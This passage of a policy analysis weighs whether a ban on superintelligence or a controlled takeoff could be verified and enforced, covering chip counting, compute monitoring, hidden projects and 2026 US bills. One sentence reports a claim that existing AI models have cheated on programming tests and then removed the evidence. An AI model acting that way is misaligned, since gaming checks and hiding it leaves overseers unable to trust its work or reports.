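The reader accepted this as a way to compare enforcement, but not as support for Krueger's conclusion. Krueger lists three coherent positions: that no international rule could slow AI much, that both stopping and finer rules would work, or that only stopping would. He excludes the view that stopping is too hard, so governments should regulate AI some other way. But someone could coherently accept that finer rules are harder to enforce and still prefer them, because more countries would sign or because the benefits are worth some cheating. The objection is right unless almost any cheating would be fatal,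 which Krueger's argument has to assume.

A commenter on Krueger's essay wanted governments to require *safety cases*, which are written arguments, backed by evidence and reviewed by independent experts, that a system is safe enough. The commenter argued that this would keep development in companies the public can see, whereas a pause would leave it to rogue groups and secret projects. America and China could also watch each other's standards rise. Safety cases would help the two countries check companies that take part, but neither country would learn anything about a project without one.

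Manheim (2026), in *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements*, largely agreed with Krueger but thought he had needlessly set treaties against regulation. Manheim argued that national laws can deal with fraud or discrimination by AI, while treaties are for races between countries. Krueger replied that he hadn't meant to oppose the two. He thinks that stopping would free each country to regulate according to its own values, because it would no longer fear falling behind.

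### What inspectors could measure

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations and sorts them by how much cooperation they need. A country can use some of them, such as spying, on its own. Others require the country being checked to let inspectors in, and a final group depends on agreements about the hardware. Nearly all the detailed proposals begin with chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it.

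In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher, the MIRI draft's lead author, explained how this might work. He estimated that about three factories make the main computing part of nearly all AI chips, though he called the figure speculative. Inspectors at those factories could record everything that leaves. Governments already restrict where the chips go, but none lets a rival's inspectors count production.

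Chips already in use are harder to find. Large sites can be detected by their power use, since an H100 consumes about as much electricity as an average home and a site with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town. Companies also tend to boast about their big data centres. For smaller sites, Scher relies on laws that require owners to report their chips, and hopes that businesses will obey or that an employee will report them if they don't. A foreign government would still have to find out whether the reporting was honest, which he admits is hard.

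Analysts outside government can already do some of the checking. Epoch AI maps large data centres from satellite images and public records, and FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using such images alongside other methods to monitor future agreements. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 megawatts may go unnoticed and could together hold a lot of computing power. At roughly 1.2 kilowatts a chip, 100 megawatts would run about 80,000 H100s, enough to match the largest training runs of 2025 in ten weeks. An intelligence agency would presumably miss fewer sites, but satellite images don't show who is using the computers or for what.

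If a country suspects a particular building, it could demand a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to a site that the other side hasn't declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but none used it in the treaty's first 25 years. A government may not want to reveal what made it suspicious, or to be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

### Checking what the chips are doing

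Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors permanent physical access to the registered sites. They hope to replace some of the visits later with devices that are hard to tamper with.

The neatest approach would be to build the monitoring into the chip itself. The chip could send a signed message that lets inspectors work out its rough location, or it could report what kind of work it is doing. By late 2025 Nvidia had built optional software for checking location. But the signature depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can make a chip in one country appear to be in another. Reporting on a chip's work is further from being usable. Scher calls chip-based monitoring the gold standard but says current chips aren't secure enough, because the adversary is a government that owns them and can take them apart.

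Inspectors could instead slow the connections between groups of chips. This would make a big training run very inefficient, unless researchers get much better at training over slow connections. Ordinary services would be mostly unharmed, because a group of chips can answer users' questions almost on its own.

A third method checks samples of the work. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a design in which neither country has to trust the other's chips:

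1. A device called a network tap records the data that passes between the computers.
2. The operator keeps the data private but gives the inspectors a *hash* of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data later.
3. The inspectors pick some of the records at random.
4. The operator puts those records into a sealed computer system, which repeats the calculations and tells the inspectors only whether they match the operator's account.

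If a fraction f of the work is forbidden and inspectors check n random samples, they have this chance of finding at least one violation:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Inspectors can only sample sites they know about, but they don't need to examine everything there. If one per cent of a site's work is forbidden, 300 samples give a 95 per cent chance of catching some of it, provided the test recognises every forbidden sample. So a company doesn't have to show a foreign government its customers' data.

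| Method | What it would tell inspectors | Main gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at factories | How many new chips exist | Hidden factories and existing chips | Export controls exist; joint counting is a proposal |
| International register of sites | Where the declared chips are | Owners who don't declare | Proposal |
| Satellite images and power data | Where the large data centres are | Small sites, and who uses them | In use |
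| Challenge inspections | What is in a suspicious building | The host may stall or refuse | Exist for chemical weapons, not for AI |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Stolen keys | Early versions exist |
| Work reports from chips | What kind of work a chip does | Owners who tamper | Early research |
| Slow links between chips | Nothing, but they hinder large training runs | Better training methods | Proposal |
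| Network taps and samples | Whether work matches the operator's account | Undeclared sites | In development |

Today's verification methods are mostly for finding large data centres, which favours a simple ban. Checking rules about permitted work depends more on methods that engineers are still developing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, is fairly optimistic that such methods can work, and argues that research now would make future agreements cheaper and less risky for national security.

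None of this would do much to verify a ban on research. Scher considers that one of the weak points of his plan.

### Plan A and the missing chips

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its scenario for a controlled takeoff, in July 2026. In it, the American government decides in the late 2020s that it can't control AI while racing China. China agrees to joint rules because it shares some of the fears and because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The two governments take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can audit.

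In Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, the rival countries start to raise the limit on AI capabilities together in the early 2030s. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as able as the most brilliant people, and use those AIs to work on alignment under heavy guard. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The technology to monitor the data centres doesn't exist yet, but Alexander expects it to take only one or two years to develop. He has recommended grants to organisations building it.

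Plan A warns against going too slowly as well as too fast, partly because treaties break down. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, lapsed in 2026, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal little more than two years after it took effect. Plan A therefore favors making use of an agreement while it lasts.

They also expect some chips to escape detection. Alexander says they estimate that 98.5 per cent of existing chips would be found. The missing 1.5 per cent would be about 235,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's figure of 15.7 million in late 2025. The stock has grown since. If it is now 20 million, 300,000 would be missing, and if gathered in one place they could match the largest training runs of 2025 in 19 days. The scenario assumes a stock of about 200 million by the start of 2029, when 1.5 per cent would be three million.

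The plan's own analysis is a little more hopeful than Alexander's round number. *Additional research for Plan A*, as quoted by a reader, estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power before the deal without giving America unambiguous evidence. It gives that range an 80 per cent chance, with a middle estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75 per cent of the projected stock. But the estimate assumes that China starts preparing only a year ahead and that American officials enforce the plan competently. Someone who distrusts those officials has no reason to accept the second assumption. The paper also says that members of the team had different intuitions about hidden projects.

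They tolerate hundreds of thousands of missing chips, even though Yudkowsky fears a single superintelligence, because they think progress depends mainly on computing power. A hidden project would have very little of it compared with everyone else. In one version of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while legal AI research uses around 100 million. They calculate that the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, and by then the legal projects would be far ahead. This calculation depends on their theory of progress being right. If someone finds a much better algorithm, the hidden project can use it too.

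Plan A also makes Krueger's breakout problem worse. It would build a vast amount of computing power and rely on rules to keep it away from the most dangerous research, so if the rules collapsed, developers could redirect it quickly. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, calls the extra chips "dry tinder". Because of this risk, Plan A calls for someone to work out a version that limits chips more tightly and algorithms less.

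One critic of the plan doubted that governments could manage the algorithms. He imagined an Indian company whose new training method makes its model slightly smarter in ways that standard tests don't register. The American agency responsible for responding has 200 staff and is also dealing with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time it acts, companies elsewhere have copied the method. He guessed that such a system could at most halve the pace of progress. He trusted governments much more to control chips and factories, because they are physical objects.

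His story is closer to the argument for blunt bans than most of what that argument's best-known advocates have written. The story is fiction, and he allowed that good AI assistants might help the agency. But Plan A requires officials to make these judgements quickly for years, while a treaty that dismantled the factories would require very few.

### Countries that can't or won't police a ban

A developer might move to a country whose government is too weak to stop it. Ten thousand H100 chips need about as much electricity as 10,000 homes, which a small power station could supply. The chips would take about 19 months to match the largest training runs of 2025.

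The leaks in American export controls suggest that weak government isn't the main problem. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. A company from Singapore, which has one of the most capable governments in the world, imported far more. The company, Megaspeed, brought in $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

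The US government left some of these openings itself. Chinese firms could buy chips through subsidiaries in South-East Asia, and orders to the region surged during 2025 and 2026. FDD (2026), a think tank that favours tighter controls, points out that when the Commerce Department addressed the loophole, it let firms keep using chips they had bought without a licence. The department also didn't require chip makers to check that their orders weren't going to such subsidiaries.

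A worldwide treaty would leave no country where the banned work was legal, and it wouldn't need every government to be competent. As with leaded petrol, the controls would fall mainly on a few suppliers. Inspectors at the chip factories could stop hardware from reaching a haven before its own police had to act, and foreign inspectors could visit the few buildings with enough electrical power. A government that can't police its territory might welcome the help.

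A government that makes money from hosting AI developers might not cooperate. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and threaten them with economic sanctions. They think the treaty eventually has to include every country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up after a couple of years if only America and China had an agreement.

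### A state that refuses

Yudkowsky and Soares expect few governments to refuse once they understand the danger. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, they compare building a superintelligence to national suicide, and point out that even North Korea hasn't used its nuclear weapons. They admit that a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of gaining great power and a 5 per cent chance of death might take the gamble. In that case, they say, other countries should make clear that they would defend themselves. They accept that if the leader's country went ahead anyway, the treaty's members might have to attack it, which could mean war.

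The American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 have been cited as a precedent for enforcing a ban by force. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but an attack on data centres in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. The governments most able to build a superintelligence are also the most dangerous to attack. Force can also damage a programme while leaving outsiders knowing less about what remains. After the strikes, Iran cut back its cooperation with international inspectors, who months later still couldn't account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

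Even with a sharp limit, governments would still have to decide when to use force. Hardly anyone would want a war over a training run at twice the MIRI cap. But if governments tolerate that run, they have to decide how large a violation would justify an attack, probably with poor information and little time. That decision is harder than most of the judgements a blunt rule is supposed to spare them.

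The threat may still do good if it never has to be carried out. Some strategists expect rival states to sabotage each other's AI projects even without a treaty, by hacking a training run or damaging a data centre. If they are right, good inspections could prevent some attacks by showing that suspicions were false. And if governments had dismantled the chip supply chain, as Krueger proposes, they would have years to try other responses before considering bombing.

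### Secret government projects

A government that helped write the treaty would be the hardest cheat to catch. A company has to hide from the police, but a government runs the police, the customs service and often the electricity records. It can also keep inspectors out of a data centre by calling it a military secret. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme in much the same way.

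Intelligence agencies already want AI chips. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated and possibly inaccurate summary of press reports, describes a secret $9 billion package to buy chips and related infrastructure for American agencies such as the CIA. If all the money went on H100s at $30,000 each, it would buy 300,000, the same number as the 1.5 per cent that might escape from a world stock of 20 million.

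One participant in the debate over Plan A argued that America and China would each always gain power from an AI slightly more capable than the treaty allows. The participant added that if the two countries were more afraid of AI, they would set a lower limit and then cheat on that. Another participant replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them. If governments believed Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence is suicide, that would remove only part of the temptation, because an AI well short of superintelligence could still help an army or a spy agency.

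It isn't clear whether a strict ban or a controlled takeoff handles secret projects better, because a ban makes any given project less likely to succeed but more powerful if it does. When a critic proposed dismantling the chip supply chain, one of Plan A's defenders answered that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little while legal AI kept advancing, but might matter a lot in a world that had given up advanced chips. After ten years of slow progress, the project could be close to automating AI research while no one else was.

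The critic was less worried because he thought spies had a more than 70 per cent chance of discovering such a project, and that countries willing to blow up their own chip factories would bomb it. He thought even a successful project would need to build robots, weapons and more computers before it could dominate anyone, which would be easy to notice in a world without them. He also believed that most AI chips fail after about five years. If so, a hidden project under his plan would have to find a much better algorithm before its hardware wore out, because no factory would be making replacements.

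## Could a ban be passed, and would it stay simple?

A government that can enforce a ban may not want one. American officials took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline within a day in June 2026, but they didn't try to stop the company from training a successor. By December 2026 no country had banned frontier AI. Two bills in the US Congress would go partway toward a ban, and they show how quickly lawmakers add conditions to a simple prohibition.

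### Why a ban looks out of reach

The companies that would have to stop are rich and politically active. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped start a group of campaign committees with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules.

Company leaders also have little freedom to stop AI research alone. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky predicts that Google would fire and replace Demis Hassabis if he tried to close Google DeepMind, the laboratory he runs. Yudkowsky also predicts that if Google gave up AI research altogether, its researchers would go to other companies.

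Some of these leaders have said they would accept a pause that others joined. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing U.S. senator from Vermont, collected their remarks at the start of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill he introduced in March 2026. Hassabis said that year that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too. Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A U.S. law could free American companies from the fear of losing to each other, but they would still fear losing to China.

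That fear is central to the Trump administration's position. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that at the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that attackers use Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. An official who believes this could oppose a halt because they take the dangers of AI seriously.

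Leaders also want the money from AI. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump was open to reasonable rules in November, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Supporters of a halt reply, as Arnold did, that any plan strong enough to work needs the same political shift as a halt. Once the United States and China had done everything a controlled takeoff requires, a halt might take only two or three more steps. One supporter of Plan A thought a halt would probably be a bit harder to achieve but wasn't sure. Plan A would automate much of the economy, so people who dislike technology in general might prefer a halt.

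The reply works against other ambitious plans, but not against modest ones. A government doesn't need a joint inspectorate to require companies to report what their systems can do, so anyone who thinks such reports would help has an easier policy to ask for. The political shift might also stop partway. A government could be frightened enough to inspect its rival's data centres and still want the AI that its own data centres produce.

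### What the public has been asked

Yudkowsky says surveys seem to show that most people think superintelligence is a terrible idea. They do show a lot of worry, but support for a ban depends on the alternative the pollster offers.

In September and October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64 per cent thought either that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI or that nobody should until it is provably safe and controllable. About 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64 per cent includes people who might be satisfied with a good licensing scheme.

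In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults a different question: whether to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or to develop AI as quickly as possible. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. That is a large majority for regulation, but Gallup did not ask about a ban.

Sanders cited newer figures in an October 2026 column for *The Atlantic*. According to Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the column, 91 per cent of Americans think AI needs safeguards, 74 per cent distrust the heads of AI companies, and 73 per cent fear that the technology could threaten human survival. The summary does not name the pollster or give the question wording, sample or date, and none of the figures concerns a ban.

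Voters have acted more readily against data centres. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in November 2026 and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. The campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A town that rejects a data centre for those reasons might accept one that pays for its own power station, so these votes are weak evidence that voters would support a ban on frontier AI.

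### A moratorium on data centres

Sanders's March bill, which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the United States, and would halt work already under way. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the lawmakers presented the moratorium as a way to allow time for federal safeguards. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

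The moratorium would be easy to enforce, because a building site is about as easy to see as an open liquor shop. One part of the definition sets measurable limits, covering any site above 20 megawatts that either can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses certain kinds of liquid cooling. Another part covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase officials would have to interpret. This vaguer part matters because the measurable limits leave out sites of 20 megawatts or less, and a 20-megawatt site could power roughly 17,000 H100s, enough to reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 hours.

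But the bill contains no limit on training, so a company that already owned 100,000 chips could keep using them to build more capable models. The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power, while the MIRI draft would also restrict how people use the chips they have.

The moratorium would also be hard to lift. Congress would first have to pass laws under which the government approves AI products before release, prevents AI from displacing workers and makes companies share their wealth with the public. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centres don't raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, that they create union jobs and receive no subsidies, and that local communities can reject them. Congress would then have to end the moratorium explicitly. So the prohibition is fairly blunt, but the conditions for lifting it are complicated, and most of them have nothing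 to do with whether an AI might escape human control.

Another clause would forbid exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training and use of AI, to any country without comparable laws. This appears to be the export limit that the promoters of a national ban added after consulting Yudkowsky. Those laws would have to cover wages and electricity bills as well as safety, so it is hard to see which country would qualify at first. The clause might therefore stop most American sales of AI chips abroad, including to allies.

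### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a more direct ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. According to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability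 to deceive people, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or modify their own functions.

Officials could read these capability rules broadly. Yudkowsky says that existing models have cheated on programming tests and then removed the evidence, which might count as deceiving people. An official who took the rules literally could ban products already on sale, while a more lenient one could decide that nothing yet qualified.

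The bill's clearest limit applies only to a temporary pause on advanced AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the limit in the House version as 10²⁵ operations of training compute, ten times the MIRI cap. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could adjust it every year. Companies could not train or modify systems above the limit, or release ones they had already finished. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. After that, developers would submit plans before starting work and get approval before release.

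The bill's rule that an inspector could apply by counting would disappear, while the one that needs expert judgement would be permanent. Tegmark moved from proposing a ban to proposing an FDA for AI during a debate, and this bill contains both. The department could also order companies to modify dangerous systems or disconnect them from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

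People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to operate. A rich company would find it harder to treat these penalties as a business expense than fines, though prosecutors would still have to prove recklessness.

Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original backer of the bill, called for a pause and a ban on "day 1". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January.

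The election improves the bill's chances of getting a hearing more than its chances of becoming law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and Trump can veto legislation until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a ban would need many Republican votes or Trump would have to change his mind.

### Calls for something milder

Most of the other proposals in the second half of 2026 would slow AI down or make companies more careful without banning anything outright. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

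Trump said that month that the United States would not slow AI development. On 29 September he and leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. A bipartisan House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency write safety standards for organisations that use AI agents, but Common Dreams notes that those would also be voluntary.

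OpenAI went further on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers could raise a limit once they showed that their safeguards were good enough. The company said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

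OpenAI suggested using *perplexity*, along with other tests, to set the limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A developer can measure perplexity during a training run and stop at an agreed level, which makes it more practical than a test for deceptiveness. But post-training can make a model much more useful without improving its perplexity, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss some of the progress that a compute cap also misses.

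The US and Chinese governments were more cautious. Berkowitz reported in September that they would hold an AI dialogue by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

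Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Public accounts of their meeting do not mention a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the planned exchange took place. The main result was an understanding that AI should not carry out major military operations without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that this understanding would not affect the race for AI supremacy. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

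| Proposal or agreement | What it would forbid | Who would apply it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes other laws | US government | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced training until safety rules exist | A new US department | Not passed; Sanders plans to revive it |
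| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nothing, since its standards are voluntary | Organisations that use AI agents | Introduced in September |
| Amodei's essay | Nothing outright | Companies, outside evaluators and governments | Two companies have promised to admit evaluators |
| White House accord | Nothing outright | The companies that signed | Signed in September |
| OpenAI's limits | Models beyond a shared threshold, until safeguards improve | AI developers | Proposed in November |
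| Trump–Xi understanding | Major military operations by AI alone | Each government | Announced in November |

Only the two bills from Sanders and his allies contain a legal ban. Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals are closer to a controlled takeoff, and the Trump–Xi understanding would let both countries build AI of any strength.

### What bargaining would do to a ban

To win enough votes, a ban's sponsors usually have to make concessions to the people who would lose most from it. For an AI ban, those are generals, leading AI companies and researchers with big computers, who are also the most able to build a dangerous system. The ban on CFCs exempted asthma inhalers with little harm, because each inhaler released only a little gas. But if a single superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, one exemption for the wrong project could defeat the ban.

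The armed forces would probably be the first to ask for an exemption. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Sanders and Casar's bill would bar any "person or entity" from building superintelligence, according to their summary, which mentions no military exemption, but the bill has yet to go through a committee. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments must not build superintelligence either. A legislator who wants to beat China could still support banning companies from building it while voting for a secret government project. China would have no reason to believe the project was only defensive.

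Leading companies could gain from a ban even without a formal exemption. Under the House bill's pause, a company could keep selling models it had already released, while a start-up could not train a competing model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The company could also use income from those sales to lobby the new department over its rules. This would be close to the selective pause that Kokotajlo feared.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates the same worry with an invented story about a law that requires a licence for models above a set amount of compute. Anything useful has to come from a few licensed companies. Their profits double, and within a few years they produce more than half of America's manufactured goods. The story is deliberately extreme, but the companies' advantage comes from the licence, since a cap that nobody could exceed would bind them too.

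An exemption for "safe" research would be hard to get right, though it sounds more reasonable. In another of the stories, a small group asks for chips to do *interpretability* research, which studies what happens inside a model. The regulator refuses, but approves large training runs by AI laboratories and defence contractors because those firms have long dealt with the government and their requests fit its forms. In a third story, a safety researcher has spent two months looking for dangerous abilities in a new model. She has found none, but still thinks the search matters most. Her manager orders her to drop it and fix the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator won't approve the launch until she does. These stories are illustrations, not evidence, but safety research has been hard to separate from other research in practice too. Researchers concerned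 with alignment helped to develop a method for training models on people's ratings of their answers. OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race.

A ban with all these exemptions would amount to nuanced regulation. Officials would have to decide which military projects are necessary and which research is safe, and a ban was supposed to spare them such judgements.

Sponsors could also gain votes by adding demands, as the data-centre bill does with its conditions on unions and electricity prices. Such demands keep the prohibition itself simple but give more people a reason to oppose the law or bargain over when it should end.

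### A ban in one country

A national ban would be the easiest to pass because it needs no treaty. A US ban would also have a large effect at first. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it tracked was in the United States, and about 15 per cent was in China.

Other countries would keep developing AI, though. Yudkowsky points out that Nvidia can sell every AI chip it makes, so chips that American companies could not use would go to buyers elsewhere. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a scenario in which researchers move to India and Australia, which Washington can't pressure because it needs their help against China. In this scenario, AI reaches the same point as before between one and four years later, but in countries that care less about safety, and the safety research that Americans did on weak systems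 in the meantime is useless. Heninger's evidence that clusters of skilled people are hard to rebuild suggests that the move would take longer, but four years is a short delay for a ban meant to last decades.

An export ban like the one in the Senate bill would slow this process. Bessent thinks Chinese chip makers are probably many years behind. Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to need about six months to catch up, but if Bessent is right, an American halt combined with strict export controls could last longer than that. Trump's claim that the United States leads by a lot also weakens his case against any pause, since a country with a long lead can give up some of it and still be ahead. But officials would have to know how long the lead was, and the pressure to end the pause would grow as the lead shrank.

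Casar says that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would make such agreements a goal of American policy, but the pause would not depend on them. A country that has already paused can more credibly ask others to do the same. But the United States would also lose bargaining power, since China would no longer have to offer anything in return for the American pause.

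### How a ban might end

A later Congress could repeal a ban passed as an ordinary law, even if the ban was called permanent. Prohibition was part of the Constitution, and it still lasted less than fourteen years. The danger from superintelligence would also be hard to see while a ban was working, whereas voters would notice the medicines and profits they were missing.

The House bill's pause depends heavily on who is president. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by understaffing the department. One who wanted to restart the industry could quickly fill the department with friendly officials, who would write weak rules and end the pause within months. International agreements have a similar weakness, and they often broke down when supporters of Plan A rehearsed them in war games.

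A ban that ended suddenly could be followed by a rush to train much larger models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law stops large training runs for four years but lets companies keep buying chips to run existing models. If their stock of chips doubled every year, their first training run after the ban could use 16 times as much compute as their last one before it. If methods also improved 1.5-fold a year, the combined jump would be about 80-fold. A moratorium on data centres would make the jump much smaller, because companies would have fewer chips when it ended.

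A temporary ban needs a test for when it is safe to resume development, and there is no agreed test. Some supporters of Plan A complain that the MIRI draft has no exit plan. Its defenders answer that MIRI does want people to build superintelligence eventually, after much more careful preparation, and that the treaty's governing body could decide whether to allow it once developers had made a credible case for safety. But if that body begins to approve AI projects one at a time, the halt has become a controlled takeoff. Unless a ban is permanent, it only postpones the need for good judgement, perhaps until people know more.

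### Does asking for a ban help milder rules?

Campaigners sometimes defend an unlikely demand by arguing that it makes smaller ones look moderate. On this view, a company that expects Congress to debate prison sentences might decide that safety tests are acceptable. The events of 2026 roughly fit this argument. OpenAI proposed its limits two months after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Trump rejected calls for more oversight in September, but said in November that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations".

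But other things could explain both changes. OpenAI had paused its own training over safety problems, and Trump had just lost both chambers of Congress and met Xi. Neither OpenAI nor Trump said the bill had influenced them.

Research on social movements gives this strategy little support. In two online experiments published in 2022, the sociologist Brent Simpson and his colleagues found that people were more supportive of a moderate group when a radical group in the same movement used extreme tactics, such as damaging property. Radical demands alone, such as a peaceful call for a ban, did not have that effect. The experiments were about animal rights and climate change, so the results may not apply to AI.

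The opposite worry is that the ban will make every AI safety measure look extreme or partisan. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". He can present his own proposals as the sensible alternative, or he may have to spend his time explaining that he doesn't want to shut down the industry.

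Steve Bannon's signature on the Statement on Superintelligence shows that a ban can appeal to the right. But the bills come from the left, and the data-centre moratorium ties AI safety to union jobs and climate policy. A Republican senator worried about superintelligence would have to vote for those demands too, or write a narrower ban.
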